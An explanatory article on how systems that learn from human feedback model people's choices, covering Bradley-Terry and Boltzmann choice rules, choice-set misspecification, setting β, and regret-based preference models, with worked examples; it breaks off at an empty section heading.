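# Models of how people give feedback to AI systems, and how accurate they need to be

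## Why learning from feedback needs a model of the person

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's reactions. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, rate a video clip, park a car while a computer records the steering, push a robot's arm away from a glass or hit the off switch. A learning algorithm then uses the reaction to change how the system behaves. Designers use this approach because goals are hard to write down. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the example of training a language model to be polite at all times. It is extremely difficult to write a scoring rule for politeness that no unintended behaviour can satisfy.

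A person's reaction is only evidence of what they want. To infer goals from a click or a shove, a system needs an assumption about why people click or shove. A *feedback model* expresses this assumption as the probability of each response given what the person wants. Every system that learns goals from people contains one, even if its designers never wrote it down.

### The basic terms

In a simple example, a walker can reach a goal by a short route of 4 steps beside a cliff or a safe route of 8 steps. Each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 10, and a fall ends the walk with a total of -100. These numbers make up a *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome or action by how much the person wants it. If the walker cannot fall, the short route scores 10 - 4 = 6 and the safe route scores 10 - 8 = 2.

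A *policy* is a rule that says how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation, such as "at the fork, take the cliff path nine times in ten". The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, here mainly the chance that the cliff path ends in a fall. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, the goal's 10 points shrink to about 6.6 at the end of the short route and 4.3 at the end of the long one. (The sums below leave discounting out.)

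Ordinary reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible under a known reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the reward function from behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir argue that this is better than copying the behaviour, because a reward function is compact and still applies when the environment changes. Suppose a person takes a long route to avoid a cliff, and someone then builds a fence along the edge. A system that copied the person's behaviour would keep taking the long route, while one that had learned the reward function could work out the new best route.

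*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a neural network trained on those judgements to rate the system's outputs.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Comparisons are the standard form of feedback in RLHF, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the usual way of using them. Its method ran three processes at once. In the first, a policy played a video game or moved a simulated robot, and a standard algorithm adjusted it towards higher reward, as predicted by a reward model. In the second, the software showed a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the person said which was better, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third refitted the reward model so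 that its scores predicted the answers collected so far. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair and between half an hour and five hours per task, and the policies learned most of the tasks.

The refitting step contains all the assumptions about people. A click shows which clip the person chose but not how much reward either clip contains, so Christiano and colleagues treated the reward as a hidden cause of the clicks. They assumed that the person adds up the reward in each clip and tends to pick the clip with the higher total, more reliably as the gap grows. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right answer is obvious. They left out discounting, which they noted could amount to modelling the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. These are all reasonable guesses about people,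 but the designers made them before collecting any clicks.

Ratings need interpretation too, even though a rating is already a number. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and keep out of the garden. People responded to the dogs with anything from a mild shock to treats, coded from -1 to +1. The researchers then added up the responses along a loop that went up the path and back through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A learner that tries to maximize total ratings could therefore keep walking the loop and never enter the house. Most people seem to have meant their ratings as comments on the dog's behavior, and a learner has to know that to use them properly.

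People also give feedback without scores, through demonstrations, corrections and interventions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed reading all of these as choices. The designer specifies the options the person had, often without listing them, and which behaviour of the machine each option stands for. Someone who demonstrates a route has chosen it from all the routes they could have taken. Someone who pushes a robot's arm has chosen one push among many, and the push stands for a bent version of the robot's planned motion. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stand still from then on rather than carry on with its plan, so whatever it was about to do probably had a low reward.

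The scheme is tidy, and researchers still use it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching off. *MAVRL* (2026) instead uses a separate probability model for each of preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and treats ratings as showing order but not amounts of reward. The scheme's weak point, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the designer may get it wrong. Steinhardt and Evans explain in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning that if a system wrongly assumes people can take an action, it may infer that they care a great deal about avoiding it. Similarly, if a walker never noticed the cliff path, their choice of another path isn't evidence of how they feel about cliffs.

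### Reward inference with Bayes' rule

Working backwards from feedback to a reward function is *reward inference*, and Bayes' rule gives its general form:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(c)}$$

$r$ is a candidate reward function and $c$ is the response the person gave. The prior, $P(r)$, is how plausible the candidate was before the response. The likelihood, $P(c \mid r)$, is how probable the response would be if $r$ were what the person wanted. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. **The likelihood is the feedback model**, the only part of the formula that connects the person's behaviour to what they want.

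Ramachandran and Amir worked this out for demonstrations. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward, sticks to one policy, and is more likely to take an action the more valuable it is. They wanted a probability for every reward function because several usually fit the same behaviour. Many later systems keep only the reward function that makes the feedback most probable, but they still need a likelihood to find it.

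Now suppose a system observes the walker take the long route once. It has the values of the goal and of a fall, but not the value this walker places on each step. Each step may be worth −1, as above, or the walker may enjoy the exercise, making each step worth 1. If so, the short route is worth 14 and the long one 18 on safe ground. Suppose the prior gives 80% to disliking steps and 20% to enjoying them, and the walker takes the route that looks better to them 90% of the time. (The choice rule specifies how this figure should depend on the difference in value between the routes.) The system still needs an assumption about what the walker believes about the routes.

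| Feedback model: the walker... | Chance of the long route if steps cost 1 | Chance of the long route if steps are worth 1 | Probability, after one walk, that the walker dislikes steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| knows that nobody can fall | 0.1 | 0.9 | 31% |
| believes the cliff path carries a 1-in-10 chance of a fall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% |
| thinks both paths safe but has their lengths mixed up | 0.9 | 0.1 | 97% |

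If each step is worth -1, the short route is worth 0.9 × 6 - 0.1 × 100 = -4.6 to a walker who fears a fall, and the long route is worth 2. If each step is worth 1, the short route is worth 2.6 and the long route 18. The walker would take the long route in both cases, so observing that choice doesn't change the system's prior about what steps are worth.

The same choice thus supports opposite conclusions. If a system assumes the walker was well informed, it infers that they probably like walking, and will lead them the long way round even after someone fences the cliff. If it assumes a mix-up, it infers with near certainty that they dislike walking.

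More data of the same sort does not help. When responses are independent given the reward function, their likelihoods multiply, so after three walks by the long route, the system that assumes a well-informed walker assigns a 99% probability to the person enjoying the steps. If the walker was in fact afraid of the cliff, more data has only raised the probability of a false conclusion. A mismatch between the assumed feedback model and the way people produce their feedback is called *mis-specification*.

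### Predicting answers and recovering wants

A feedback model, together with the reward function inferred under it, can accurately predict what people will answer or do, or accurately recover what they want. These two kinds of accuracy are easy to confuse.

A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still be wrong about what the person wants. In one model of the walker, they know the path is safe and enjoy walking. In another, they fear a fall and dislike walking. Both models give a 90% chance of the long route, so measuring predictive accuracy on this path can't show which is right about the walker's wants. Adding a fence would help distinguish them, provided the walker knew about it and the system could observe which route they then took.

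In real cases, the wrong account of what a person wants may predict their behaviour better than the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as liking boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A system that models the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would drop it below 99%. One reply is that people study differently for an exam than for pleasure, so more detailed data would favour the true explanation. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but cite a precedent from language modelling, where models built on the tree structure of grammar predicted less accurately than cruder ones that treated text as a chain of words. The precedent shows that a better explanation can predict less well, but not how often this happens.

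Habitual mistakes cause the same problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that predicts the next cigarette perfectly but infers that the person values smoking has failed at its main task, which is to learn what the person values.

The gap exists in language model training too. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the standard comparison model can fit votes exactly even when annotators, the people who compare the outputs, share a consistent bias. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 point on reflection, but B's familiar format gives it a 2-point head start with every annotator. The fitted scores will reproduce the votes perfectly but wrongly put B ahead by 1 point. The paper also separates comparisons that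 are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent paragraph. Both produce votes near 50-50, so collecting more votes of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Some uses, such as forecasting clicks or imitating a competent driver, only require predicting what people will do. Christiano, in an essay on goal inference, accepts that a simple account of human error has been good enough in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally. The difficulty comes when a system should do better than the people it learns from. Christiano argues that this problem stays wide open even if the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. Such a table would let the system imitate the person perfectly, including their mistakes. To improve on the person, the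 system has to know which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and it can't tell this from the behaviour alone (a later theorem makes this precise).

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a mis-specified model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Skalse and Abate think it is unrealistic to expect a behavioural model with no mis-specification outside certain very narrow domains, so designers need to know how much error in the model reward inference can tolerate.

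### Where the question comes from

In the 1950s, statisticians and psychologists worked out how to infer hidden scores from pairwise choices, and Christiano and colleagues took their equation from that work. Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Russell and Andrew Ng (2000), gave algorithms for it that assumed the observed behaviour was optimal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), traces modern RLHF to work on learning from preferences in 2011. The 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, and developers of large language models later adopted it. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the appeal of this approach partly to the fact that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from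 a machine but can judge the machine's attempts.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists "systematic human error" in training signals as a research problem. The causes it names include idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It assumes that the system being trained knows more about the task than its human judges, and that the system's outputs have a true quality that is knowable in principle, even if no judge can see it immediately. Its proposals include weighting judgements by the judges' confidence, pooling several judges' answers, and letting judges confer or take longer. The aim is to recover what is good, and predicting the judges' answers is only a means to that end.

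The institute's assumption that true quality is knowable may not hold everywhere. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal with two organisers from the institute, ask what human feedback signals measure and describe human values as hidden, dependent on context and changing over time. The assumption is safe enough for code that either runs or crashes, but on questions of taste or morals, people may have no settled preference for a feedback model to recover.

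## Choosing the rule that turns values into choices

The earlier table assumed that the walker takes the better-looking route 90% of the time, however much better it looks. That is too crude for real use, because people mix up two nearly equal routes far more often than they mix up a good route with a disastrous one. A choice rule replaces the flat 90% with a probability that depends on the values of the options. Most systems that learn from human feedback use the same choice rule.

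### From noisy judgements to a formula

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Someone who compares the same two specimens on different occasions will not always pick the same one. Thurstone explained this by proposing that each specimen makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical level, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The distance between the typical levels can then be calculated from how often the person picks each specimen. In his simplest version, the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve of the same width for every specimen. If a person prefers specimen A to specimen B 84% of the time, A's typical level is higher than B's by 1.41 times the standard deviation of a single impression.

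Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct". He thought that pooling many people's judgements was safe only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. This condition also matters when many annotators train one reward model.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons that, in its modern form, uses a logistic curve:

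$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two options. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, and it is hard to tell apart from Thurstone's model in ordinary data. If both predict that people pick the higher-scoring option 73% of the time at some gap in scores, then at twice that gap Thurstone's predicts 89% and Bradley-Terry 88%. But at six times the gap, Thurstone's predicts about 1 mistake in 10,000 choices and Bradley-Terry about 25, so a designer who uses Thurstone's model will treat a blunder as much stronger evidence that the person has unusual wants.

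Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959, for any number of options and without mentioning noise. As Germán Rodríguez explains in lecture notes on these models, Luce required only that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. Each option then has a fixed positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. If the weight is the exponential of the option's value times a number β, the result is *Boltzmann rationality*:

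$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the better option.

The formula also follows from Thurstone's model with a different noise distribution. Suppose that, when choosing, the person perceives option $i$ as worth $r_i + \varepsilon_i$ and picks the option that seems best. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn independently from an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-\beta x})$. The noise has a narrower spread when β is larger.

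Now hold option $i$'s noise fixed at $x$. Option $i$ beats option $j$ if $\varepsilon_j$ is below $r_i - r_j + x$. Because the draws are independent, the chance that $i$ beats all its rivals is the product of the separate chances. Writing $t = e^{-\beta x}$, each rival contributes a factor of $\exp(-t\,e^{\beta(r_j - r_i)})$, and $t$ itself has density $e^{-t}$. Averaging over $t$ gives

$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t} \prod_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-t\,e^{\beta(r_j - r_i)}\right) dt = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\beta(r_j - r_i)}} = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

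*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) connected the two older theories through this noise distribution, also called the double exponential. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule without assuming noise. If all one knows is how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that assumes nothing further, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. These derivations help explain why the rule is popular, but they are not evidence that people's errors follow this distribution.

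On safe ground, the walker's short route is worth 6 and the long route 2, a gap of 4 points. With β = 1, the chance of taking the short route is $1/(1 + e^{-4})$, or 0.98. With β = 0.25, it is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The flat 90% in the earlier table corresponds to a β of about 0.55. The walker who feared a fall faced wider gaps, of 6.6 or 15.4 points, so β = 0.55 gives them a 97% or nearly 100% chance of taking the long route. Using these chances instead of the flat 90% hardly changes the result in that case, and the probability that the walker dislikes steps stays just under 80%.

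### What the rule assumes

Any fault in the rule affects a lot of systems. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list the Bradley-Terry model as the basis of standard RLHF and also of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was, and puts these scores into the same logistic formula. So a developer who drops the reward model still has a feedback model. (In papers on DPO, β usually means something else, the strength of the pull towards the original model.)

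The rule gives each option one score, which does not depend on the other options available. Preferences must therefore be transitive, so someone who mostly prefers A to B and B to C must mostly prefer A to C. The rule also determines how strong that last preference is, because the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the difference in scores, and the differences add up. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time, which anyone with data on all three pairs can check. Raheja and Pochhi point out that real preferences are sometimes cyclic, because different attributes decide different comparisons. One answer might beat a second on accuracy, the second might beat a third on clarity, and the third might beat the first on brevity.

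Under this rule, errors must also become rarer as the gap in value grows. A person with β = 1 who faces a gap of 10 points should err about once in 22,000 choices, but a tired annotator would probably err more often. Christiano and colleagues account for this by including a 10% chance of a random answer in their model, which keeps the error rate from falling below 5%.

*The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) derived the logit rule from conditions on behaviour alone. One condition is that adding the same amount to every option's value doesn't change the chances of choosing each option. The others are that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on which other options are available, how good a third option is, or how the options are labelled and presented. After reviewing behavioural experiments, Breitmoser concluded that people seem to violate the conditions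 on presentation and on the value of third options.

### Near-copies of an option

Luce's condition, that other options make no difference to the odds between two options, fails badly when options are alike. Suppose half of a town's commuters take the train and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. Commuters who don't care about colour should still split evenly between train and bus, but the rule predicts that only a third will take the train. The University of Chicago course handout *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attributes this error to the assumption that noise is independent across options. Whatever makes someone lean towards the red bus on a given morning will also make them lean towards the blue one. Thurstone's full equation had a term for correlated impressions, but he set it to zero to simplify the calculations.

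The same problem arises in the walker example. At β = 0.25, the chance of the long route is 0.27. Adding a near-copy of that route, one that passes a tree on the other side, raises the chance of taking a long route to 0.42. With ten such variants, it is 0.79. A system that uses this rule to infer preferences from choices will predict long walks for someone who prefers short ones, only because there are more ways to take a long walk.

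Robots meet this constantly, because the paths an arm can take form a continuum in which nearly every path has close neighbours. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each option's weight by the number of options like it. In simplified notation,

$$P(i) \propto \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j s(i, j)}$$

where the similarity $s(i,j)$ is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the walker's two long routes are identical, each counts for half and the chance of a long route returns to 0.27. If they are half alike, it is 0.33. Bobu and colleagues measured similarity by features of the path, such as its distance from an obstacle, and used a statistical fit to decide how close two paths must be to count as similar.

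In a test of the idea, 80 people recruited online chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. In fact, 41% did. The analysis of the second group included only 37 people, so the result is enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to confirm the LESS prediction. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither rule predicted.

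It is less clear whether LESS helps in learning rewards. In simulations, each rule inferred the reward function better when the simulated person followed that same rule. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm that was carrying a mug. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the software compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In a task about keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier conclusions from a single demonstration when the sample of paths was small. When the software pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was steadier. The experiment could not show which rule was more accurate, because the participants' true reward functions were unknown. The best evidence for LESS is in predicting choices among options that fall into visible clusters.

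### Saying what the person could have chosen

The denominator of the rule adds up everything the person could have chosen, so the designer has to decide what that was. The scheme of Jeon and colleagues writes this into the formula:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

$C$ is the set of options and $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. In a comparison, $C$ contains two clips and each stands for itself. The scheme also covers evidence that does not look like a choice. An engineer who writes a reward function by hand chooses it from the many they could have written. The function stands for the behaviour it produces in the environments they had in mind, so a robot can rely on it there and should stay uncertain elsewhere. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that the household chose to keep off the carpet.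 A system can combine several such signals and give each its own β.

Researchers can disagree about the set of options even for a single button. Jeon and colleagues treat the off switch as a choice between stopping the robot and doing nothing. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a choice among all the moments at which the person could stop the robot. Suppose a robot guide plans to take the safe 8-step route, and standing still carries no penalty. At β = 0.25, a person who decides once at the start lets the robot finish with probability 0.62. For a person who chooses among all nine possible end points, the probability is 0.30, because the other eight, all mediocre, share the rest.

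A robot that is wrong about which options a person considered can badly misjudge what they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

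If a person does something outside the set of options a robot assumed they had, the robot can easily tell that its assumption was wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the robot has assumed the wrong set but the person's choice still looks possible. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set of paths across a grid with patches of lava, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers measured how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the right set.

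| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Was the best path open to the person? | Average reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | -0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | -0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

When the best path is among the person's options, the robot's error about those options does little harm on average. The robot becomes overconfident if it assumes too few options and underconfident if it assumes too many. Freedman and colleagues proved that these errors cancel out if the person would give the same feedback from the actual set of options as from the assumed one, and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

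The loss of 2.06 comes from a few extreme cases, the worst of which lost nearly 25, while the median loss was 0. A person who has only bad paths to choose from picks the least bad one. If the robot's set contains that path and otherwise only better ones, the person appears to have chosen the worst option. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long paths, when in fact they dislike both.

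Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large set, because this makes the extreme cases less likely. But a set that is too large can still do harm, as it does in the peanut example and in their one test with a realistic human bias. In that test, the person considered only paths that end at the goal, the robot's set contained one extra path, and the robot lost 0.67. In the other experiments they drew the sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the averages in the table are a poor guide to how often each error would occur with real people.

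### Setting β

Comparisons alone cannot reveal β, because the rule always multiplies β by a value. A β of 0.25 with a gap of 4 points and a β of 1 with a gap of 1 point both give a 73% chance of choosing the higher-valued option. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains that choice data identify only the product, which is why analysts commonly set β to 1. He adds that the parameter's existence still matters when someone applies the model in a particular context.

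With β set to 1, a reward model's scores measure value in units of human noise. This scale doesn't affect which route is best, since multiplying every reward by four leaves the order unchanged. But it matters when another term is combined with the reward, as in RLHF, which usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Annotators who answer more consistently produce wider gaps between scores, so the same penalty setting restrains the trained system less.

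Setting β to 1 is also harmless only when the designer uses a single kind of feedback. One of a person's comparisons and demonstrations may be much noisier than the other, even if both reflect the same reward function. A designer who sets β to 1 for both assumes that they are equally noisy.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this matters. They calibrated β by giving a person a known reward function, asking for feedback that fits it, and finding the β that makes the answers most probable. For example, if someone told to use the walker's point values takes the short route 73 times in 100, their β is about 0.25. In simulated grids, inference with a fitted β did about as well as with the true one, but inference with the default of 1 did much worse when the simulated person was very noisy.

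Too high a β does more harm than too low a β, and the walker shows why. Suppose the prior again gives 80% to disliking steps, the walker does dislike them, and they take the long route by mistake. A system that uses β = 0.25 lowers its 80% to 60%. One that uses β = 1 lowers it to 7%. If the walker correctly takes the short route instead, the two systems reach 92% and 99.5%. The cautious setting costs little when people are right and saves a great deal when they are wrong. Ghosal and colleagues proved the general version: when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Their advice is to err on the low side. (With unlimited data from someone who really is Boltzmann-rational, a wrong β is much less serious, as a theorem discussed later shows.)

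A low guess also causes problems when the system decides what to ask. Jeon and colleagues found in their test environments that a robot should start with demonstrations and switch to comparisons for fine-tuning, but Ghosal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on β. A demonstration can reveal a lot because the person picks from every possible path, but a noisy person will often pick one that reveals little. A well-chosen comparison removes the uninformative options, so comparisons are better at low β. In one simulation, the person was reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1), and a system that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly.

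A study with seven people in a small grid agreed with the simulations, though a study that small is weak evidence. The participants gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered easy comparisons. Fitting β improved what the system learned from the demonstrations, made little difference for the comparisons, and helped most when the system chose its own questions. The calibration step is harder to apply in practice, because it assumes that people can adopt someone else's reward function on request.

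Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who made systematic errors, such as caring too little about later rewards. It did not help with optimists, who overrated the chance of good outcomes. Under the Boltzmann rule, no reward function reproduced the behaviour of extreme optimists well. For extremely short-sighted people, many reward functions fitted the behaviour well, and about equally well, so the system still could not find the right one. A good fit therefore doesn't show that fitting β has corrected for the bias.

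### When no score fits the data

Bradley-Terry scores can't represent a person's circular preferences, but training on that person's answers still produces scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what those scores are.

Pukdee and colleagues first established that for true scores to exist, the odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ must equal $h(y)/h(y')$ for some positive function $h$, across every pair of answers $y$ and $y'$ that people compared. Developers can guarantee this by drawing the winning answer from a pool of good answers and, independently, the losing one from a pool of bad answers. The researchers warn that the model may be wrong for datasets in which someone made the winning answer by editing the losing one, since the two are then far from independent.

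If no scores satisfy the condition, training finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. It measures closeness by *KL divergence*, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over pairs. Pairs that people compared more often count for more.

The scores therefore depend on which questions the designer asked. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the fitted model gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compared A with C, the fitted model matches the data perfectly but predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time, when they actually do so 27% of the time.

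More data cannot fix the error that comes from using the wrong rule. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether they had settled would not notice the problem.

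The choice of pairs matters with real data too. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. Models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety got 74% and 75% of the test pairs right. A model trained on a third dataset had less widely separated scores but got 78% right, because its comparisons covered more of the differences that mattered in the test. The model trained on data from the same source as the test got 82%. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

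### The objection that people are not like this

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that the whole approach is too simple, because people are far from rational and unbiased, and no universal formula will describe how they respond to a learning system. They want models that are personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task that an expert does easily, but still judge attempts at it well. A doctor may evaluate a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose interest during a session, while most feedback models stay fixed.

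Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers use simple models mainly because they keep learning tractable, and that realistic models will probably make learning harder. They offer 18 research questions but no replacement formula. The simple rule is still practical because it handles many kinds of feedback in one calculation and has only one parameter, β, to fit. Fitting β helped even with some people who did not follow the rule. The rule can also accommodate part of what Lindner and El-Assady ask for, since β can differ between people, kinds of feedback and even individual comparisons.

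No value of β can represent a person who reliably picks the worse option, because any β above 0 makes the better option more likely. If a walker would be better off on the short route by their own standards but takes the long one nine times out of ten, the best-fitting β is 0, and the system learns nothing from their choices. If the system can also adjust the reward function, it will conclude that the walker enjoys the exercise. In such cases the designer can keep the formula but has to change the values that go into it, for example by using what the walker believes each route is worth.

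## Deciding what the person is judging and what they mean to convey

A choice rule needs a number for each option, and the designer has to decide what that number measures. Someone comparing two clips of a walker might add up the rewards in each clip, judge how good the walker's decisions were, or consider where the walker is heading. These criteria can lead the same person to opposite answers, even with the same goals and the same β. The person may also pick the clip that will teach the system most, even if they like the other one better.

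### Partial return, regret and change in expected return

The total reward in a clip, which Christiano and colleagues assumed people compare, is its *partial return*:

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a clip of $T$ steps, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$. Whatever happens after the clip doesn't count. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use two clips of a car near a brick wall to show why this is odd. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the partial return of its clip, but the coming crash falls outside the other clip, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

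Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting point. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most an agent can expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

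Each term is how much worse one action is than the best action, so a clip where every action is the best available has a regret of 0. The model puts the difference between two clips' regrets into the usual logistic curve, so the person is more likely to prefer the clip with less regret.

If chance plays no part, the values in the middle of the clip cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(G(\sigma) + V^*(s_T)\right)$$

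The negative of the right-hand side is the *change in expected return*, which is the reward the agent collected, plus the reward it can still collect, minus the reward it could have expected at the start.

Suppose the cliff path is closed and two clips start halfway along the safe route, 4 steps from the goal. In one the walker takes 3 steps towards the goal, and in the other 3 steps back. Each clip has a total reward of -3, so partial return predicts that the person is equally likely to prefer either one. From the halfway point, the best possible total is 10 - 4 = 6. After approaching, the walker is 1 step away and can still get 9, so the regret is 6 - (-3 + 9) = 0. After retreating, the walker is 7 steps away and can still get 3, so the regret is 6 - (-3 + 3) = 6. With β = 1, regret predicts that the person will prefer the approaching clip with probability $1/(1 + e^{-6})$, or 99.8%.

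Regret and change in expected return differ when luck affects the outcome. Suppose the cliff path is open again, with a 1-in-10 chance of a fall, and the choice of route is a single decision. One clip shows a walker crossing the cliff path unharmed and collecting 6, and another shows a walker taking the safe route and collecting 2. The crossing was a bad decision even though it turned out well, because the cliff path is worth -4.6 on average.

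| What people judge by (β = 1) | Chance of preferring the approach to the retreat | Chance of preferring the lucky crossing to the safe route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | 50% | 98% |
| Change in expected return | 99.8% | 98% |
| Regret | 99.8% | 0.1% |

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the interface can influence which they do.

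A system that assumes the wrong quantity will still find a reward function that fits the answers. If people nearly always pick the approaching clip and the system assumes partial return, it has to attribute the 6-point gap to the steps themselves, so it infers that a forward step is worth 2 points more than a backward one. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a similar case in chess. A player who cares only about winning will often choose clips in which the opponent loses the queen, but the system shouldn't conclude that capturing queens is a goal in itself.

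Sometimes the mistake is harmless. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and know how the environment works, a reward function inferred by assuming they judge by partial return still ranks policies correctly in that environment. The mistake causes problems when the environment changes. For example, a system that has learned a penalty for backward steps will be slow to turn back for a new shortcut.

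### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

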